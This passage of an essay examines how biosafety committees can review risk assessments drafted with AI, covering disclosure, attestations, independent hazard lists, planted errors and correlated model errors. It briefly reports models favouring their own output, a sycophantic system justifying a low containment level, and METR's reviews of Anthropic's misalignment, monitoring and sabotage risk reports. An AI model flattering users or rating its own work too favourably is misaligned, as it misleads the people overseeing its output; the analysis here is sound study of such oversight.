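The letter distinguishes three ways an applicant might use AI: to write the non-technical summary, to write the main content (such as descriptions of the procedures) from notes, and to check an application for ethical risks or inconsistencies. These uses deserve different treatment, because writing the main content is the closest to drafting a risk section with AI, while checking the application could help an applicant find hazards they had missed. A form with a single box for "AI used" would not distinguish between them.

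In a letter, Robinson names false information, data security and public trust as the main concerns, and warns that a single invented reference could have "disastrous consequences" if an applicant used it to justify a licence. That is possible, but guidance that dealt only with references would not protect committees from hazards left out of the assessment.

### Is it enough for a person to verify the text?

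Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, the director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes, thinks boards should care about how, and how much, AI influenced a study's design rather than whether anyone used it. There is no federal standard, so each institution has to set its own threshold for acceptable use. Pahlevan-Ibrekic told Kusterbeck that a good start would be for researchers to disclose their use of AI and take full responsibility for verifying everything it produced. They would have to confirm, among other things, that the output was valid, reliable and complete.

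This approach has practical advantages. It lets scientists use a tool that may find hazards they would miss, and a person is always accountable for the result. It also treats AI text much like text from a colleague or last year's form, which PIs have always been able to use.

Hosseini and colleagues reply that transparency does not solve the problem of responsibility. They accept that disclosure is enough when researchers use AI to write a journal article, because the authors answer for the content. But an application to a review committee is supposed to show the team's own ethical planning, and a team can disclose its use of AI without having done that planning.

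They also point out that other scientists can criticise a published article and a journal can retract it. Applications to review committees are not normally public, so if the committee misses a mistake, the first sign may be an injury. Keeping a person involved is not a reliable safeguard either. They cite retracted papers whose AI material got past several authors, editors and reviewers, including a paper with an anatomically absurd picture of a rat.

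Both sides want a person to remain in charge. They differ mainly on whether someone who has verified a text has also done the thinking that the text is supposed to show. Hosseini and colleagues don't want to exclude AI altogether, and they suggest that it could help investigators include every section an IBC requires. They list whether researchers may rely on AI for the risks and safeguards as a question for future policy.

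Verification may be enough to catch false statements. Jones can confirm that HEK293 cells are human and that a cited paper exists without having written either sentence. Verification works less well for omissions, because Jones can't tell from reading a list of hazards whether it is complete. Pahlevan-Ibrekic's requirement that the output be complete is therefore the hardest to meet, and it matters most for safety.

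Hosseini and colleagues' position also has a weakness. If an application is evidence of planning only when the team wrote it, a committee needs to know who wrote it, and it usually can't find out. Human authorship is also weak evidence of planning, as Jones's original five sentences show. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that many reviews already rely on checklists and argue that AI could make this worse. They may be right, but a rule against AI drafting would not by itself make a careless PI plan the work.

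### What penalties can change

Under the July policy, a PI or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. The penalties explicitly cover negative attestations that are deliberately false, but a PI can also face them for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody anticipated. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance matters to payment under federal false-claims law. That law covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as lying, so a PI who signed an AI-drafted assessment without reading it might be liable.

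These penalties should deter most people from lying and give PIs a strong reason to read what they sign, but they do less to prevent honest mistakes. Suppose a team studying a human virus that barely infects mice plans to pass it from mouse to mouse until it grows well, a standard way to create an animal model. An AI system drafts the rationale and describes the aim as "an improved mouse model", but doesn't mention that the passaging may also change which species the virus can infect. The PI thinks of the project as model-building, finds nothing wrong with the draft and attests that the policy's restrictions do not apply. That answer might be correct, if the change poses no wider danger, but nobody has considered whether it does. Fear of losing five years of funding would help only if it made the PI go through all seven outcomes or ask another virologist.

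In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 negative attestations would be wrong without penalties, five because the PI lied and 15 because the PI made an honest mistake. Penalties deter four of the five lies, which leaves 16 wrong attestations. The federal body audits 250 of the 1,000 at random, the most it is allowed to, and catches every error in them. On average it finds four, so 12 remain, about 11 of them honest mistakes.

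If the penalties also led PIs to find five of their own mistakes, about eight wrong attestations would remain after the audit. AI drafting could raise or lower that number. A PI might find a problem by using an AI system to compare the plan with each of the seven outcomes, or might accept a draft that leaves the problem out. If honest mistakes doubled from 15 to 30 and PIs caught none of them, about 23 wrong attestations would remain after the audit.

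Severe penalties may also lead a PI to flag routine work to be safe, which would leave the review entity and federal body less time for the projects that need it. A PI who discovers during a study that the attestation was wrong must stop and report it within 24 hours, but may be tempted to keep quiet if reporting could end the laboratory's funding.

Attestations would probably be more reliable if PIs signed for things they can know. Jones can't know that a list of hazards is complete, but can truthfully state that the laboratory will use the dose on the form, that the team checked each procedure against its actual plan, and that a named person looked for hazards the draft had missed. It would also be easier to prove that a statement of this kind was false, because it describes something Jones did or didn't do.

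### Undisclosed use

Disclosure rules depend on proposers answering honestly, and there is often no good way to check whether they have. Hosseini and colleagues accept that some uses of AI may be undetectable and that restrictions would be very hard to enforce.

The consequences of disclosure affect how many people answer honestly. If a committee gives extra scrutiny to applications that disclose AI use, a PI who wants a quick approval has a reason to say nothing. Ohio's equal treatment largely removes that reason, but then the answer makes no difference to the review. A committee could reduce the problem by asking every applicant the same follow-up questions about the hazards.

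Hosseini and colleagues suggest two ways to make disclosure more informative. Developers could be required to embed watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI output. These would fail if the PI rewrote the text thoroughly or used a system that didn't add them. Researchers who disclose AI use could also upload the original output with the application, perhaps only when AI did more than define terms, check grammar or improve readability. A committee could then see what the PI had changed. If the AI system proposed 1% bleach and the PI corrected it to 10%, someone has probably checked that line. An unchanged draft would be a reason to question the PI, though it could also mean that the draft was good. Only researchers who disclosed AI use would upload anything, and committees already short of time would have more to read.

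Even imperfect disclosure could be useful for research. If the form recorded whether a person or an AI drafted each assessment, federal auditors could compare the error rates of the two groups. They would have to audit about 1,400 attestations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1.6% to 3.2% at the 5% significance level. Undisclosed AI drafts among the supposedly human-written ones would make any difference look smaller than it was.

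## How can a committee form its own view of the risks?

Signing gives a PI a reason to be careful, but the committee still has no second opinion. To get one, members have to start from something other than the risk section, such as the planned procedures, the laboratory or the investigator's spoken answers. The table lists five ways to do this and a sixth procedure, planting errors, which measures how well the committee is doing. The times in the table are assumptions.

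| Procedure | What it is most likely to catch | Extra time per application |
|---|---|---|
| Listing hazards before reading the risk section | Omitted hazards | 45 minutes for each of two members |
| Biosafety officer's own assessment | Wrong containment level, omitted hazards | 2 hours |
| Questioning the PI without the document | Details that nobody in the laboratory has chosen | 15 minutes for everyone present |
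| Linking each claim to its source | False statements | 1 hour for the PI |
| Inspection | Generic safeguards, missing equipment | 1 hour |
| Planting known errors | Nothing directly, but it shows how much the committee misses | 3 hours per planted error |

### Listing hazards from the bare methods

An administrator sends members the application's descriptions of procedures, materials and equipment, but holds back the risk section. At least two members separately write down what could go wrong at each step. They read the proposer's list only after finishing their own, so it can't influence what they write.

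For Dr Jones's protocol 23-02, the comparison might look like this:

| Step | Hazards a member might list | Jones's risk section |
|---|---|---|
| Making the vector in HEK293 cells | Recombination into a virus that can replicate; pathogens in the human cells; a splash in the eye | Covers the first two |
| Centrifuging | A tube breaks and releases an aerosol | Aerosols, with no source named |
| Injecting the mice | A needle-stick; a bite | Needle-sticks only |
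| Changing cages within 72 hours | Contact with soiled bedding; another chance of a bite | Neither |
| Dissecting the mice | A cut from a contaminated blade | Contaminated sharps |
| Sorting cells | A blocked nozzle sprays droplets containing the vector | Aerosols, but not the sorter |

The committee would go into the meeting with questions about bites, splashes, bedding and the cell sorter. Members don't need to be virologists to think of some of these. For example, a community member who once kept mice could have thought of the question about bites.

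Members should make their lists of risks alone. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) found that people who brainstormed together produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately, mainly because those in groups had to wait their turn to speak.

Separate lists also give a rough idea of how many hazards everyone missed. Suppose one member lists eight hazards, another lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second member found half of the first member's eight. If the second member's six are also about half of all the hazards, there are about 12 in total. The two lists contain ten different hazards, so about two are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs an inspection missed. The method assumes that the members work independently and that all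 hazards are equally easy to think of. In practice both members will tend to miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

The evidence for forming a view before reading the proposer's assessment is mixed and comes from other kinds of decision. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional reading beforehand were less likely to agree with the system afterward, whether it was right or wrong. The student groups that discussed logic puzzles before seeing a chatbot's advice behaved similarly. Rejecting good advice should be less of a problem when listing hazards, because members add to the proposer's list instead of choosing between two answers, so a real hazard in the draft stays there even if no member thought of it.

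Michigan State's committee reviewed five applications in January 2026. If two members spent 45 minutes each on every application, that workload would take seven and a half hours in total, or a little over an hour per person when split evenly among a committee of seven.

The method can't reveal hazards in steps the application leaves out, such as cage changes that an AI system omitted because the grant proposal didn't mention them. Drafts also tend to mix safeguards into the procedures ("inject using a self-retracting needle"), so someone has to remove these first, or members will assume the problem is already solved.

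### The biosafety officer's own assessment

Some universities already require an assessment by someone outside the laboratory. At the University of Alabama, the biosafety officer assesses the risks of each submission before the committee meets. The officer determines the risk group and containment level, reviews the facilities and equipment, and checks the staff's experience. A preparatory committee then looks for gaps and gives the principal investigator feedback. At UMass Dartmouth, the chair, the biosafety officer and an administrator assess the risks together. When an application doesn't need the full committee, a designated reviewer must confirm that their assessment is complete and accurate.

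An officer who sees applications from every laboratory is well placed to notice a containment level that looks too low. An officer who also inspects laboratories may know about a hazard that an AI draft left out, such as a crowded bench. Visiting experts could also notice the low containment level, but they probably wouldn't know about the bench.

However, both universities begin the assessment after the PI submits the completed form, so the officer has probably read the proposer's risk section by then. The officer could instead write a short assessment from the methods before reading that section, which would take little extra work.

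The committee may also start to rely on the officer's assessment as it used to rely on the PI's. UMass Dartmouth sensibly tells its chair to encourage members to "think and vote independently". But the chair has already helped to write the assessment, so members who disagree with it would be disagreeing with the person running the meeting.

The main burden is staff time. At two hours each, 100 applications a year would take five working weeks, and some institutions have only one biosafety practitioner or none. ABSA International has asked NIH to set standards for funding biosafety oversight comparable to those for IRBs and IACUCs. One anonymous commenter in its surveys wanted safety roles to be dedicated positions, so that institutions could not add them to an existing employee's workload.

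The same commenter suggested a cheaper way to avoid wrong containment levels. Researchers would enter a biological agent's properties into a national online tool, which would return a minimum level that nobody could negotiate down. This could prevent a sycophantic AI system from justifying level 1 for a lentiviral vector. But the researcher, or an AI system, would still supply the properties, and a tool that uses only those properties can't account for lab conditions such as a crowded bench.

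### Questioning the investigator without the document

A committee can ask the principal investigator (PI) to discuss the experiment for 15 minutes without looking at the form. A PI who doesn't fully understand the form can still sign it, but would find this discussion hard. A committee member might ask how the team settled on the dose, where a used needle goes between the mouse and the sharps bin, and what would make the team stop work. If an AI system filled in the dose, the PI may not know where the figure came from.

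UMass Dartmouth already encourages PIs to attend meetings to answer questions. The committee would learn more from those conversations if the PI put the document aside, because a PI who has it open can read out the relevant paragraph. The committee could also talk to the student who will give the injections, who may know more about the room than Jones does.

Questioning would make some existing rules easier to enforce. Alabama requires the form to be completed by someone who knows the project, its risks and how to control them, preferably the PI or a full-time member of the laboratory. An AI-drafted form might satisfy this rule if such a person had supervised the drafting closely, and a short conversation is probably the easiest way to find out whether they had.

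Questioning the principal investigator in person favours people who speak fluent English and stay calm in front of a committee. Reviewers shouldn't judge scientists by their accents or their prose. It helps to ask practical questions and to let the investigator sketch the room or bring a colleague. Exact figures are a poor subject for questions, since a careful scientist may have to look them up.

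A PI could rehearse with an AI system before being questioned, but a PI who practises explaining what to do after a needle-stick also learns what to do. A more serious limit is that questioning won't reveal a hazard that neither the PI nor the committee has thought of.

Michigan State's committee had 18 minutes for each application, and 15 minutes of questioning would take up most of that time. The biosafety officer or a single member would therefore have to do most of the questioning before the meeting.

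### Sources and inspection

Linking claims to sources moves some of the checking back to the proposer. Next to each claim, the PI quotes the supporting passage from a paper, names the laboratory record, or says that the claim is the PI's own judgment. Reviewers can then see which claims they can look up and which need a specialist. The earlier estimate allowed 12 minutes to find and check each reference. If having the passage cuts this to four minutes, checking 12 claims takes 48 minutes instead of 144.

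A committee with less time could check a random sample. If two of the 12 passages don't support their claims, checking four at random has about a 58% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers who find one have good reason to check the rest.

AI systems can produce quotations as quickly as claims, so a full column of sources doesn't show that the PI has read any of them. Links also don't help the committee find hazards that the assessment omits.

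Inspections give a committee evidence about the laboratory itself. Alabama's biosafety officer makes scheduled and random inspections, and PIs there must also audit their own laboratories every year. At UMass Dartmouth, the officer reports findings to the committee, which can use them when it reviews the next application. One commenter in ABSA International's surveys asked NIH to consider safety inspections when it awards grants, and nine people liked the comment, more than liked most of the others. This change would give institutions a financial reason to inspect properly.

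Inspectors should bring the approved list of safeguards and the hazard lists that committee members wrote from the proposal's methods. They could also ask staff to rehearse the procedure before the work begins, for example by injecting a dummy mouse with coloured water. If someone has to carry a used needle across the room, the inspector will see it. A rehearsal takes longer than a look at the equipment, so it makes most sense for procedures that are new to the laboratory.

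### Planting known errors

A committee could adopt all of these procedures and still not know how many errors it misses. It could find out by planting errors in some risk assessments and counting how many it misses. Airport security does something similar when it inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that staff are checking.

A biosafety committee's administrator would get the principal investigator's consent, then delete a listed hazard or weaken a stated safeguard in the copy that members read. After the discussion, the administrator would reveal the change and restore the original text before the vote.

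Research on scientific peer review suggests that committees might find it difficult to identify risks themselves. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Those reviewers worked alone, so a committee that pools its comments should do better.

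Suppose a committee catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. With so few errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If it also found nine real omissions over the same period, it probably missed about six others, out of a total of about 15. At one planted error a month, this test would take 20 months.

The estimate depends on which errors are planted. An administrator will tend to remove familiar hazards, whose absence is easy to notice, so the committee may seem better at spotting omissions than it is. Using omissions from real accidents or other committees' minutes would make the test fairer. There is also a small risk that someone forgets to restore the removed text, which would leave a real hazard out of the assessment.

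### AI tools for reviewers

Hosseini and colleagues report that the University of Pittsburgh has tested AI systems from OpenAI and Google by having them screen animal protocols for common errors. Experts then reviewed every protocol for more complex problems. On average, at least 80% of the errors the systems flagged were real. The systems had trouble interpreting and comparing tables, including those that classify drugs or the animals' pain and distress.

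This is good enough to be useful, because a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly. But precision doesn't measure what a system misses. A tool that raises ten flags, eight of them correct, has a precision of 80% whether it missed two errors or 20. The trouble with tables also matters for biosafety, because agents, doses and toxins often appear in them.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious system, Chat-IRB, for research on human participants. Developers would train a language model on review boards' documents, past decisions and local policies, and could let it look up the institution's own records. Chat-IRB would check applications for completeness, flag ethical problems, write a preliminary review and compare the application with earlier decisions. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that boards might rely on it too much, and want people to stay involved and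 audit it.

Comparing decisions could reduce the kind of inconsistency that Plous and Herzog found between animal committees. But past decisions are a poor place to look for hazards that no committee noticed at the time. A system trained on approved lentiviral studies would learn that applications like Jones's normally pass.

Tests of such tools are still early. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan gave three older chatbots ten cases from human-subjects review. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the chatbots identified conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could accurately and consistently extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese protocols and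 consent forms. A reliable tool of this kind would save reviewers some reading, but it would miss any risk that the documents leave out.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest using AI after people have finished their own review, to look for issues they overlooked. This order also makes sense for hazard lists, because the tool can add to what members found without influencing their first thoughts. A preliminary review that arrives with the application would influence them. Hosseini and colleagues also suggest that a biosafety tool could compare a proposed genetic modification with published ones, which would help a committee that lacks the right specialist.

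They want any institution that uses such tools to validate them and run them on its own computers, because applications can contain confidential details such as the rooms where animals live. This would be expensive, and a small university with one biosafety officer is unlikely to manage it alone. They also want federal rules to say that an AI system can't vote or count towards a quorum.

### Correlated errors

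If a committee uses an AI tool to check AI-drafted applications, the tool's errors may be correlated with those of the drafting system. Suppose that each of 1,000 experiments has one serious hazard, and the drafting system misses the hazard in 100 of them. The committee's tool makes its own list of hazards from the methods and also misses 100.

| How the tool's 100 misses are distributed | Where the draft also missed the hazard (100 cases) | Where the draft found it (900 cases) |
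|---|---|---|
| Independently of the draft's misses | 10 | 90 |
| Mostly on the same difficult cases | 60 | 40 |

The tool finds 90% of hazards in both rows, but both systems miss ten hazards if their errors are independent and 60 if they are correlated. A biosafety officer who missed 30% of hazards, whether or not the draft had missed them too, would leave 30 undetected. The officer is therefore a better second checker than the tool when the systems' errors are correlated, despite being three times as likely to miss a hazard overall.

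The officer's errors would also be somewhat correlated with the draft's, because some hazards are hard for everyone to spot. In this example, the officer is the better checker only if they miss fewer than 60% of the hazards that the draft left out.

Several studies have measured how similar the errors of different models are. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two large sets of test questions and a résumé-screening task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Similar models agreed more on their errors. More accurate models did too, so a committee that uses two of the best models may get the same error from both.

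A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and some of that agreement came from flaws in the test. These studies may therefore overstate how often models share a real misconception.

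They also measure something slightly different from how often a second system finds a hazard that the first one missed, which is what a committee needs to know. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer. When models got a legal question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

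If the best model was one of the 15, it was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, while all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. So at least one other model was right on about five in six of the questions the best model missed. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

Disagreement between models is more useful in hazard review than in a legal test, which needs a single answer when nobody taking it knows which model to believe. A committee should pool every hazard that any model suggests, without taking a vote, and have a person remove the irrelevant ones. This requires more reading, and five lists as error-prone as GPT-5.2's in the LABSHIELD test would waste much of a biosafety officer's afternoon.

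### Would another developer's model help?

Hosseini and colleagues warn that if models from the same company both draft and review applications, the reviews could become too favourable. Some evidence suggests that models favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that recent models preferred their own output to better human work.

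A committee that asks the drafting model to assess its own risk section is therefore likely to get too favourable an assessment. Using a model from another developer should reduce this bias, but the two models' errors probably won't be independent, because Kim and colleagues found shared errors across developers, particularly among accurate models. The committee also has to know which system wrote the draft to choose a different one, and a PI who hasn't disclosed using AI won't have named it.

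Giving the tool different information may help more than choosing a tool from a different developer. If the committee gives it only the methods, it can't favour the proposal's risk section. Asking it to list hazards, rather than whether level 2 is adequate, also gives it less opportunity to approve of anything. The committee could add information that Jones's system probably never had, such as inspection reports, floor plans and records of past needle-sticks. Two copies of the same model with different information might together miss fewer hazards than two different models that both read Jones's summary. This is a guess, but the mock applications already described would make it easy to test.

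### Safety documents in other fields

Other fields have longer experience of reviewing safety documents written by the people who want approval. In a safety case, the organisation responsible for something dangerous sets out the argument and evidence that the thing is safe enough to use. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

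Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, and that its authors had missed it. Because the aircraft had flown for some 30 years, people assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing off the work without properly reading BAE Systems' reports.

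The Nimrod safety case was a long document with little thought behind it, and it was written without an AI system. The accident is a single case, and Haddon-Cave knew where to look because the aircraft had already caught fire. But a committee that has approved dozens of lentiviral studies without an accident could easily assume that the next one is safe, just as people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

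Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases become shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown", meaning produced by the people who know the system. AI drafting makes long documents easier to produce and can remove the need for local knowledge, so it tends to make risk assessments longer and less home-grown. An IBC could respond simply, and at no cost, by setting a page limit on the risk section.

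Nuclear power may soon provide a closer comparison. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a project to have AI draft the engineering and safety reports for nuclear permit and licence applications, with people refining the drafts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a strong check on such reports, whoever writes them, because its staff can run their own computer simulations of important accidents and compare the results with the applicant's. An IBC has no comparable model of a needle-stick injury, so a member's separate list of hazards is about the closest it can get.

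AI companies also write risk assessments of their own products, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the company's August 2026 report. It covers the section on the danger that models will act on aims their developers never intended.

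Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have learned this from it.

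Another part of the report shows how an accurate summary can mislead. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it could plausibly exceed two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A risk section that calls Jones's dose "below the level of concern" could likewise be true but omit that the dose is only just below that level.

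Outside reviewers can also get a report changed. In May, METR (2026) published its review of an earlier Anthropic report, along with an updated review that anticipated revisions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

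Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. This review may well have found real mistakes, but it can't replace a reviewer like METR, because models tend to make the same errors as each other and to favor their own work.

METR's access had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's account of it. Members of an institutional biosafety committee are in much the same position when they haven't visited a laboratory and rely on a biosafety officer who has.

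But an IBC, unlike METR, can insist on seeing the material behind the risk section, because the experiment can't start until the committee approves it. For protocol 23-02, that material would include the vector map, the laboratory's written procedures and its records of past accidents. If an AI system drafted the risk section, the committee could also ask for the notes and prompts that Jones gave it, which would show whether Jones had asked what could go wrong or had asked for a routine level 2 study.
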